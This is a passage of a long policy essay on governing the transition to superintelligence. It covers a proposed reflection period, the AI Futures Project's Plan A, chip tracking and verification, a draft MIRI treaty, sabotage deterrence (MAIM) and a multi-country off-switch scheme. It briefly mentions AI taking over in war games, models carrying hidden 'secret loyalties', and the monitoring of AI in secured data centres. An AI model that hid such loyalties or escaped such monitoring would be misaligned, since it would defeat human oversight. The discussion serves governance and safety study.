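Space is on the list because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a country or company that claimed resources in space first could dominate everyone else without attacking anyone. Forethought adds that if people may keep whatever they can grab, they have a reason to race, even if racing wastes resources on faster probes. The rule on votes is there because, with one vote per copy, whichever AI copied itself fastest would win elections.

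Hanson's point remains a problem for human control. A ministry might let AI draft its rules, then let it handle appeals, and then stop hiring people who could do either. None of these steps is permanent on its own, but together they might be. As a safeguard, staff could run essential services without AI for a few days each year to check that they still can.

Stocker thinks it is backwards to make the world safe first and reflect afterwards. Ending the danger of nuclear war might take a world government, but whether to have one is the kind of question people are supposed to reflect on first. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Long reflection* notes the resulting argument that achieving safety and keeping options open can't be separate stages. This argument is convincing for permanent safety, but countries can also agree to temporary measures, such as two years of data centre inspections,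 that would leave the larger question open.

### Who takes part, and with whose advice?

A convention of governments would leave out many of the people whose future it decided, because a dictator's delegate represents the dictator. Citizens chosen by lottery could sit alongside the official delegates, and permanent decisions could require a majority in each group as well as the consent of rival blocs. A dictatorship could still intimidate its citizens, so they would need a secret ballot.

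Access to AI advice could matter as much as votes. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if only a small group has superintelligent help, others may struggle to hold that group accountable. They favour wide access to such help, excluding dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons. For a negotiation, this would mean giving every delegation the same model on the same day, with the same computing time. Otherwise, a host with a better model could predict what the others would concede and put loopholes in the draft that nobody else noticed.

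But if all the delegations relied on one model, a secret loyalty in it could influence them all at once. They should have models from at least two independent developers, and their own experts should be able to examine the models. This would also preserve some variety of opinion. One commenter on Dai's essay thinks moral progress comes largely from people with different blind spots correcting each other, which becomes harder if a few AI models do most of the thinking.

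Dai doubts that people would reflect well in any case. He argues that they are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, care a lot about status, and are easy to manipulate. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, he adds that AI seems likely to make things worse, or at least not much better. He thinks a solution would need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept.

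Experiments give some support to both hopes and fears about AI advice. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. AI improved people's results while they had it, but after about ten minutes of help, those who lost access did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

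Neither experiment tested whether people reasoned better about their values. Still, delegates would be wise to write down their own reasons before they consult an AI, and to hold some sessions without it. The conspiracy experiment is encouraging only if the AI is honest, since a dishonest one might be just as persuasive.

Ord is more hopeful than Dai because moral understanding has improved greatly over three thousand years, even though few people had the freedom to think about it for much of that time. Dai's own hope also rests on this progress. Dai's pessimism strengthens the case for postponing permanent decisions, since people who reason badly should avoid choices they can't correct. But it also makes it less plausible that a few months of discussion would be enough.

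### Which abilities stay restricted

During a reflection period, AI help with pandemic weapons and unsupervised hacking would remain restricted until defences were ready. There would also need to be a limit on using AI to build much stronger AI, because a participant who did this in secret could make the discussion pointless. AI help with strategy, law, science and argument should stay widely available, since people need it to judge each other's proposals.

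Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk, argues that superintelligence would by default end liberal democracy. Today the most powerful person in the world has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful. Whoever controlled a superintelligence could have such an advantage over everyone else, who would then keep their freedoms only as long as the controller allowed it.

Dickens considers a gradual remedy in which developers would give everyone a capable AI assistant, then make a new model that was only slightly better, so that it could not defeat all the older ones combined. They would give everyone that model too, and repeat the process. He gives this at most a 10% chance of working and would much rather have a treaty against building dangerous AI. A developer might keep the new model for itself, and attackers with powerful assistants might do catastrophic damage before anyone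 could stop them.

His prediction depends on one group getting far ahead, which several well-matched developers might prevent. If he is right, though, a reflection period that began only after superintelligence would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the superintelligence, which is a strong reason to begin earlier. His condition for each new model is also a useful test before approving one. Nobody knows how to measure reliably whether a model meets it, but contests between old and new models, for example in hacking, could reveal an obvious failure.

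### How the period would end

Stocker expects somebody to break the agreement. If the first to settle the galaxy gains enormously, everyone is tempted to go early, and the more likely others are to cheat, the less there is to gain from waiting. Let V be what a completed reflection is worth to one party, B what it gains by breaking the agreement first, and q the chance that everyone else keeps it. If a party that waits gets nothing when another one cheats, waiting pays only if:

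q × V > B

Suppose that six powers take part, that V is 100 and that B is 60. If each of the other five has a 90% chance of keeping its word, q is about 59%. Waiting is then worth 59, slightly less than the 60 from cheating. Stocker concludes that once everyone knows cheating is rational, the reflection has no chance of lasting. But by the same reasoning, if each power were 95% reliable, waiting would be worth 77 and they would all have a reason to continue. Inspections could raise q, and an early agreement to share the gains could raise V.

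Hanson fears the opposite, that the period might never end. People could get used to a static world of debate, and if ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could block that forever. Officials whose jobs depended on the period would have a reason to prolong it. Extensions from a month to a year to ten years would then look much like lock-in escape velocity. The difference is whether the people who extend the period become harder to remove.

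Limits on AI development should therefore expire on a set date unless a majority renews them, and the officials who enforce them should have to leave office after one or two renewals. But votes should not be too frequent. Twelve monthly votes, each with an independent 90% chance of passing, would have only a 28% chance of all passing. The first extensions could last a month or two, and later ones a year.

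Permanent choices should require much broader consent, and participants could approve them one at a time. Before they approve one, the people who stand to lose most from it should have the same AI advice as its supporters and enough time to argue against it, and participants should look for a reversible way to get most of the benefit. Rules for mining asteroids might be ready within a year or two, because many of the questions are factual. Whether AI systems should vote or whether parents should redesign their children depends more on what people value, and if Torges is right, AI can't do much to speed up those decisions. Some of them may have to wait until today's children are old enough to take part.

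Stocker also doubts that there is a single answer. Athens and Sparta each had virtues that the other's way of life ruled out, and more thinking would not have combined them. But people don't have to agree on one ideal before the reflection period ends. MacAskill mentions the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposal for a world of many communities, each with its own vision of utopia. People would be free to leave any community, and no community could impose its vision on others. A reflection period could end with a few common rules that protect this freedom and forbid weapons of mass death, while people continue to disagree about the rest.

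## What does a full plan for the transition look like?

A reflection period can last only if every company and country able to build superintelligence refrains from doing so for years, including those that distrust one another. The most detailed proposal for this is Plan A, which six researchers set out in July 2026 in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A is also written as a story, but it is a recommendation, not a forecast. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the US government makes only good decisions in the story, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Larsen (2026) argues in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that rival proposals are harder to judge because nobody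 has publicly worked them out in as much detail.

The plan has four principles: slow AI progress down, publish the research, spread AI widely, and keep the ability to undo the progress if the agreement fails. The authors' estimates of the chance that governments will do something like this range from 5% to 20%. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments do. He recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, except possibly "Plan S", an indefinite halt to AI development.

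### From a deal to superintelligence

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to regulate frontier AI jointly. Without the deal, companies would build superintelligence in 2030. China accepts partly because it is behind, and an enforced draw is better than losing.
2. The two countries count their chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips are in data centres too big to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The authors expect to trace 98.5% of them.
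3. Each country moves its chips into licensed data centres, where the other can send inspectors and install monitoring devices.
4. While they set this up, companies stop training new models for about six months. Existing models continue to serve customers.
5. Training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate in the early 2030s. Most other countries join in return for access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.
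6. In the mid-2030s development stops at AI about as good as the best human experts in nearly every profession. Developers keep these systems in secured data centres under constant monitoring, and use huge numbers of them to work out how to make stronger AI trustworthy.
7. Around 2040, if that work has succeeded, governments give trusted AI the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, and superintelligence follows. If the work has not succeeded, the halt continues.

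Even with this slowdown, the economy in the scenario grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Governments limit chips and robots so that the economy at most doubles each year, and use the revenue to pay every citizen a dividend. The dividend is meant to protect against concentrated power as well as poverty, because people without wages lose much of their bargaining power. It is a weak protection on its own, since someone who lives on a government payment is badly placed to oppose the government.

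### Why ten years and not fifty

A longer delay would leave more time for research, but Alexander gives several reasons to expect the deal to fail eventually. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Training costs may also fall until dangerous models can be trained on a university's computers, which inspectors could not find.

Inspectors also miss 1.5% of chips. If China hid that share of its chips in a secret project, its monitored data centres would have about 66 times as many (98.5 / 1.5). The paper calculates that the secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

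Kokotajlo points out that people who fear hidden projects should fear today's open race even more. If a project with 1.5% of the chips could reach superintelligence in two years, and speed were proportional to the number of chips, a project with the other 98.5% could do it in 11 days. Speed probably isn't proportional, and he suggests it would take a few months, but the argument holds either way. If AI progress needs very little computing power, the open race is extremely dangerous, and if it needs a lot, a hidden project will be slow.

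That is a good reason to prefer the deal to a race, but it does not show that the deal would be safe for a decade. Kokotajlo says governments could adjust the pace of the open projects to stay ahead of a hidden one. But speeding up during the long halt in the mid-2030s would end the halt, and by then the hidden project would have had years of published research to copy.

### Open research, closed weights

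Under a proposal called total research transparency, the data centres that train frontier models would publish their activity in real time, so anyone could see how a company designed and trained a model. The weights would remain secret, even from the company's own researchers, and the public would not see customers' conversations.

Publishing the methods would help other companies catch up, so that dozens around the world could work near the frontier and none could gain a lead that makes a coup possible. Everyone could use the resulting models, but only through a company's servers, where the safeguards stay in place. A terrorist could read the methods but would have no licensed data centre in which to train a model. This is better than publishing weights, which gives a terrorist the finished model and does less to help a new company build the next one.

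The plan would also ban any further advanced open-weight models, though Kokotajlo wrote in a discussion of the plan that it would still work acceptably without the ban. When a reader objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, one of the plan's authors agreed that they probably would eventually, but hoped that defences built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst. Defences such as vaccines are slow to build and may not be ready in time, which is a reason to keep the ban at least for models with dangerous biological abilities.

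In *total research transparency would be nice* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra explains what outsiders would gain from published research. She had just helped run a months-long assessment of the risk that AI companies lose control of their models. METR had to say in advance why each piece of information it wanted to publish mattered, which left little room to discover dangers nobody had thought of. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss everything the companies had shared. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

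With total transparency, outside scientists could examine everything before deciding what mattered. Researchers at rival companies, who have the expertise and a motive to find fault, could object as soon as a company broke a rule. It would also be much harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model that an army might use.

Cotra calls total transparency "a very tall order" because governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up very valuable trade secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a weaker system based on outside auditors, which METR is trying to develop. Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He disagrees because auditors can be corrupt or miss something, but he thinks total transparency may be the part of the plan least likely to happen.

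### Mutually assured compute destruction

A slowdown creates a danger because the world would keep building chips while the deal lasted. Suppose a country is one year from superintelligence when the deal begins in 2029, and its stock of chips then doubles every year. By 2033 it has 16 times as many. If the deal collapsed then and AI development sped up in proportion to the chips, the remaining year of work would take about three weeks, leaving the public and other governments almost no time to react.

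The proposed remedy is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. If the deal failed, both would return to roughly the number of chips they had at the start.

One way to do this is to make chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country, much like the signed messages in Bostrom's proposal for a global company. In case someone bypasses the codes, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China could build its own in Canada. Each could then seize the other's sites, though the staff would presumably wreck the chips before the enemy arrived. Kokotajlo thinks seizing these sites is less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at a data centre outside Washington. If Canada or Mongolia refused, he expects other countries would host the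 data centres in return for money or influence.

A country that used this power would have to expect to lose its own new data centres in retaliation. Let p be the chance that the rival's project leads to disaster, H the harm if it does, and C the cost of losing the data centres. Destroying the rival's chips is worthwhile only if:

p × H > C

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 100 and C is 10 when the deal begins. A government should then act if it puts the chance of disaster above 10%. If the economy comes to depend on AI so much that C rises to 50, the government should act only if it puts the chance above 50%. The threat would therefore weaken as AI became more important, and a country could take larger risks without provoking a response.

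Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, raised a similar objection, which Kokotajlo discussed in 80,000 Hours' interview. Kokotajlo wants the cost to be high so that nobody destroys an economy over a tariff, and he would handle smaller threats through diplomacy. He also notes that a higher cost gives both countries more reason to keep the deal. He accepts, though, that an American company might one day make a plausible but mistaken case that it could build superintelligence safely, and that other countries might be too unsure to stop it.

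*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay with a long reader discussion, adds two problems. Radar can detect a nuclear missile launch, but the warning of an AI breakthrough might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A country whose economy relied less on chips could also gain by destroying everyone's chips, even if no AI project was dangerous.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve. If the deal broke down, countries would have no stockpile of chips to race with and would need a long time to build one. Kokotajlo finds this reasonable but prefers his own version, because nobody can uninvent a better training method and because he thinks new kinds of AI are riskier than more copies of a familiar kind. Extra chips could also run designs that are safer but less efficient. But Davidson's version has the large advantage of not depending on a weapon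 that leaders might be afraid to use or tempted to misuse.

### What governments could see

The two countries can enforce the deal only if they know what the chips are doing. By the mid-2030s AI would do most of the economy's work, so anyone monitoring the chips could see almost everything. According to the critical essay, the equipment in the data centres would give governments physical access to the traffic in readable form.

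The plan does provide for "zero-data retention", under which an AI company stores nothing that a user sends, but it limits how much computing power can offer this. The essay gives the limits in H100 equivalents, a measure based on one of Nvidia's data-centre chips. At most 100,000 could offer full zero-data retention worldwide, and only for comparatively weak models. Another 100 million could offer a probabilistic version, in which privacy is a matter of chance. The limit for chips with no such protection is 100 billion. The fully private share at those limits is:

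100,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 1 / 1,000,000

In a world of 8.3 billion people, that is one fully private chip for every 83,000 people and about 12 chips without the protection per person. These are upper limits, so the private share would be larger if the world built fewer chips. With 100 million chips in total, up to one in a thousand could be fully private.

Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would probably be worse under most other plans, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did with it. Another reader pointed out that the US government can in theory already watch conversations with any model on a company's servers. A third answered that the government normally has to demand records from the company and give a reason, whereas access to the hardware would let it skip both steps. That difference is important because the company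 would then have no demand to challenge in court.

Kokotajlo also wrote that the plan would work with a much larger private share. If so, the authors have little reason to keep the limit so low. He hopes inspectors could eventually use an AI auditor that examines a data centre's activity, reports only whether it breaks a rule, and is then erased. Nobody has built one yet, and a government that already had access to the raw traffic might not bother to use it.

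### Who would settle a disagreement?

In one episode of the scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress towards AI that learns while it works. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other and bargain, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts it too.

The critical essay objects that an agreement is supposed to replace exactly this. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for disputes so that the stronger country doesn't simply win. Few leaders would put their economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what steps would come before any destruction. There is also little reason to expect whoever can threaten most effectively to make wise decisions.

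Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to propose, and that open research and bargaining would still be better than the current race. He said they would gladly adopt a better procedure. He also denied that they want a global regulator, because each country would regulate its own companies. The critic has the better argument, since a threat to destroy data centres is most dangerous when no milder step has to come first. The countries could at least agree in advance to suspend a disputed experiment for a month while experts from both sides examined it.

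### Would China want the deal?

The essay also argues that China is unlikely to see a need for such an intrusive agreement. China makes more batteries, robots and electricity than the United States, and its leaders may not believe that a lead of a few months in AI could decide the future. Kokotajlo accepts that China would have less reason to agree if it caught up, but says the United States would then have more. He thinks Chinese leaders probably aren't very worried about losing control of AI at present and expect their position to improve with time. Even so, he guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

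Under the plan, China would get American training methods, and the United States would keep its advantage in chips. Smuggling could ruin this bargain even if both governments wanted it to work, because China can't declare smuggled chips that it can't find, and Americans might assume that it was hiding them.

Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to do the same. China would take the offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some of the drawbacks of regulation. He expects China to gain only a little in the meantime, since much of its progress relies on copying American work.

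### Would published methods help secret projects?

A reader of AI Futures Project's launch announcement objected that the danger comes from ideas as well as data centres. If researchers can publish freely, the reader argued, somebody may discover a training method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader would restrict advanced AI research to people with security clearances, as governments do with nuclear weapons research.

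Kokotajlo answered that the plan already includes serious efforts to slow such discoveries. He wrote that stricter secrecy might have some benefits but would make it harder for the public to judge whether a model was safe. Another participant noted that the US and Chinese governments would still learn of any breakthrough, and each could use it in secret.

Publication has a drawback. The episode about AI that learns on the job describes the published discovery as a huge gift to any secret project. Publication is therefore safest for methods of testing and controlling models. If a discovery would greatly reduce the number of chips a project needs, inspectors from several rival countries could examine it before it was published. That would be less democratic than full openness, but such a discovery could defeat the chip count that the whole deal depends on.

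### Would those in charge keep their promises?

Another reader of the critical essay argues that for any plan that prevents catastrophe and also limits the power of those who carry it out, there is a similar plan that prevents catastrophe without the limits, and that the governments in charge would always prefer it. They could, for example, keep the inspections and drop the privacy rules.

Kokotajlo replied that concentration comes in degrees, and that several governments, some of them democracies, are much less dangerous than a single dictator. That is true, but it doesn't explain why those governments would keep the limits. The group's own war games suggest that the worry is realistic. About ten of them began with the United States and China agreeing to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than those that began with a race. But in one, as Kokotajlo remembers it,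 developers made AI trustworthy, and the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi. In roughly two others, a new American administration ended the restrictions and AI took over. Ten games among people who know the plan well are weak evidence about how governments would behave, but they show how the plan could fail.

Published research would not stop a president who had enough support to act openly. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the government might take over the AI companies, which could be more popular with voters than a complicated treaty. Kokotajlo suggests that the Supreme Court or a committee of Congress should oversee the president's decisions about AI. That would make it harder to drop the limits quietly, especially if the same law created the inspections and the privacy rules and made each depend on the other.

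### If there is much less time

The plan's dates are already in doubt. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's forecasts had become only slightly shorter in August 2026. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

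METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's view. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the fastest version of the group's earlier forecast gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by then. All six authors now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their main model, adjusted to match METR's findings, gives a median date of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

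All these forecasts depend heavily on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that a good plan has to work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later.

Plan A as written would fail the first of these tests, because a deal in 2029 would come too late. The monitoring equipment is also a problem. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash programme to build new monitored data centres would take 6 to 18 months, so one that began today would finish between June 2027 and June 2028. Until then, governments could verify a halt only by crude methods, such as switching chips off and sending people to check that they are cold. Governments could do this immediately, but it would cut off hospitals, businesses and everyone else who uses those chips.

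The order of the steps would have to change too. The plan halts AI development in the mid-2030s, at AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. If such AI could arrive before 2028, governments would need to begin the long halt almost at once, and regulators would lose the years of slowly rising limits in which they were supposed to gain experience. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that inexperienced regulators will approve a dangerous model early on. Lifland and colleagues therefore call for a pause or a substantial slowdown now, ideally a pause by the whole industry followed by an international agreement.

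### What could start without the full plan

Several parts of the plan need no agreement with China. Its smaller policies include limiting the gap between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else, which even the critical essay's author supports. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news report, says that under the plan, companies would give the public access to advanced models that they now use only for internal testing. For hacking and pathogen design, this access would still need the grades and checks that companies apply to released models.

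Kokotajlo also suggests requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research and training, so the rule would cut that share by 60%. He guesses that progress would slow by 25% or 50%. Customers might pay less, and officials would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing. A company could try to disguise research as work for customers, so inspectors would have to check some of the work.

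The government could protect employees who report dangers, require companies to publish more about how they train models, and hire more people who can test those models. It could also fund monitoring equipment before anyone needs it. Kokotajlo estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that each new data centre would cost 0.1–1% more. The think tank IFP recommends tracking where American chips are sold and using the existing US–China talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. These steps would be useful even without a treaty, and would shorten the wait for one if leaders decided they wanted it.

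Other parts of the plan work only if the United States and China both agree to do them. If only the United States published its companies' training methods, it would give up much of its lead and learn nothing about Chinese projects. If it put its new data centres within China's reach without getting the same power over China's, only the United States would have a reason to keep the peace.

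## What could enforce the rules, and who would check the enforcers?

Plan A starts with a count of chips because chips are the part of AI that inspectors can find. Training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Making them requires Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and, as Koopmanschap and Barten note in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), fast memory that only three firms produce. Weights and training methods are much harder to control. The weights of Kimi K3 fit on one hard drive, and researchers carry training methods in their heads. Enforcement can therefore limit who builds stronger models and who runs huge numbers of copies, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

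### What inspectors can see

Sales records can help identify who owns most frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million such chips to their owners. They think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

An owner's name doesn't show where a chip is now. A chip can help prove its location by answering signals from several computers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the computer that sent the signal. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, estimate that this method can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometres, usually enough to identify the country.

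The US Congress may soon require such checks. The Chip Security Act would let companies use inspections, written statements or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March the chip industry's association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia, one of its members, privately told him it could comply. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that in early December congressional leaders agreed to put the act into the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

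Even a precise location doesn't reveal who is using a chip. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, so the chips never enter China.

Governments rely mostly on companies to tell them how AI chips are being used. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report large training runs until President Trump cancelled it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no independent check on the figures companies report in the EU, the United States or Britain.

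Inspectors could test a developer's report by repeating part of the work. The developer would save the state of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun the calculations and compare the results. If a developer falsified 5% of the intervals, inspectors who reran 60 of them would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one false result. Inspectors would need to see the code and data, which companies guard closely, and they could test only the chips that the developer had declared.

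Future chips might count their own calculations and stop at a licensed limit, or produce a cryptographic proof of the training they had done. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become common enough to matter.

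| Method | What it can show | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Who owns a chip | In use, with large gaps |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Nvidia has the technology; the US bill has not passed |
| Cloud billing and power records | Unusually heavy computing | Companies keep them for their own purposes |
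| Reports of training runs | The declared size of a run | Some laws rely on them, but nobody verifies them |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a report is true | Proposed |
| Tamper-resistant meters in chips | What a chip has computed | No working prototype known |

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. Until those methods exist, a treaty would need people inside the data centres.

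### A treaty with limits on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted amount. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council, which would decide by consensus. Existing models would stay in use.

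Suppose an engineer reports that a warehouse in China holds 1,000 undeclared chips. The United States raises its concern, and China has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is poor, the United States asks for an inspection. If the council approves, China must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the inspectors find the chips, the council can order China to hand them over, require more monitoring or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member country may sabotage or bomb the site, but it must publicly explain its target and stop once the threat has ended.

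Under this procedure, China can veto the inspection because it sits on the council, and the United States could do the same if China accused it. The accuser would then have to accept the refusal or act alone.

Finding the warehouse would be even harder. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In their sample, it recognised every site that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and a shipping container can hold 100 of the chips. Even a site with 100,000 might escape detection if its owner tried to hide it.

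The treaty's threshold is low enough for such a site to break it quickly. An H100 can do 9.9 × 10^14 calculations a second. If it averages half that speed, n chips reach the ban after:

10^24 / (n × 4.95 × 10^14) seconds

A banned run would take four years on 16 chips, 23 days on 1,000 and just over two days on 10,000. A group of 16 is too slow to matter much, but a site that satellites would probably miss could complete a run in under a month. One such run would be unlikely to produce a superintelligence, since by 2025 companies had trained about 30 models with more than ten times as many calculations. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the calculations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year, so the same hidden chips become more dangerous over time.

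For this reason the treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training. Governments would interview AI researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that rulers could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because it could give one to ten people control of superintelligence.

That comparison with a race is reasonable, but it doesn't solve the problem of two governments abusing the treaty together. Under the process described in MIRI's *Summary*, the council would review military action, so the United States and China would be judging themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether states would accept enough monitoring for such an agreement to work.

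### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect countries to break any AI treaty that has no threat of force behind it. Their strategy handles terrorists and rival powers separately.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose three measures against terrorists: tracking chips, protecting weights from theft, and having companies block malicious users. If smugglers diverted a shipment of chips, for example, the chips could detect that they were in the wrong country and disable themselves, and the smugglers could face fines, criminal charges or a ban on receiving more. Countries would also agree never to publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues don't try to make weights safe from a superpower's spies, because they think doing so could take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies.

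Between rival powers, "Superintelligence Strategy" relies on a threat it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Any country that tries to dominate the others with AI should expect them to sabotage its project. If American spies learned that a Chinese company had handed all its research to AI systems, with no humans directing them, the United States could demand an inspection. If China refused, American agents could secretly corrupt the training or make chips fail more often. The next steps would be an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Plan A's compute destruction is a similar threat, but two governments would agree to it in advance, whereas MAIM could begin without an agreement.

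The most serious criticism is that spies may misread a rival's activity or miss it entirely. A sudden purchase of chips could be for a superintelligence project or a new cloud service, and a better training method might leave no visible sign. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that mistaking ordinary activity for a bid for superintelligence could start an unnecessary war, while missing a real bid could let a rival win.

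False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% chance in a given year that a rival is close to a breakthrough. The spies detect 90% of real breakthroughs and raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. When they raise an alarm, the chance that it is real is:

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

Five out of six alarms would be false, though inspections could improve these odds.

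The threshold for sabotage is also blurry. METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic while humans still directed it, and there may never be a particular day when humans stop directing it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that sabotage might not set a project back enough to deter anyone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe it.

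Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a race to superintelligence invites sabotage whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and that clear warnings and inspections would make it less dangerous. They also argue that vague lines can deter. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the line. They are right that the temptation to sabotage already exists, and their proposals are useful for making a race less dangerous, but this does not show that threats could hold back a dangerous project for years. MAIM would also give intelligence agencies and heads of government more secret power, with no procedure for others to review their decisions.

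### One body to watch, and many countries able to stop it

The 2026 Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) tries to keep the threat of force while dividing control over it. An international organisation would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure places, develop AI there and monitor everything it exchanged with the outside world. The organisation itself could use the most advanced systems only for limited purposes, such as safety research and building defences. Member countries would have their own means of shutting it down.

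Suppose monitors catch a member country using the organisation's AI to design a forbidden weapon. The organisation withdraws the country's access to its best models. For worse violations, it can withdraw all advanced models and then ordinary computing power, but each harsher step needs more votes. If the country seizes the data centre on its territory, about 30% of the members can switch off the chips remotely. If that fails, any country with suitable missiles can destroy the building, which the plan would put far from cities.

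The low voting threshold is the best part of the design. In an organisation with 50 member countries, any 15 could shut down the computers, so a ruler who wanted to keep them running would have to win over or intimidate 36. But any 15 countries could also threaten a shutdown after everyone's hospitals and banks had come to depend on the computers. The proposal allows for a higher threshold, although raising it would make a dangerous project easier to protect.

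These checks work only if the off-switches work, and nobody has built any that could withstand an organisation with the world's best AI and physical control of the chips. A corrupt leadership might disable the switches before the members noticed, and few members have the missiles to respond. The plan would also press reluctant countries to join by announcing in advance what would provoke intervention, and those threats could start the conflict the organisation is supposed to prevent.

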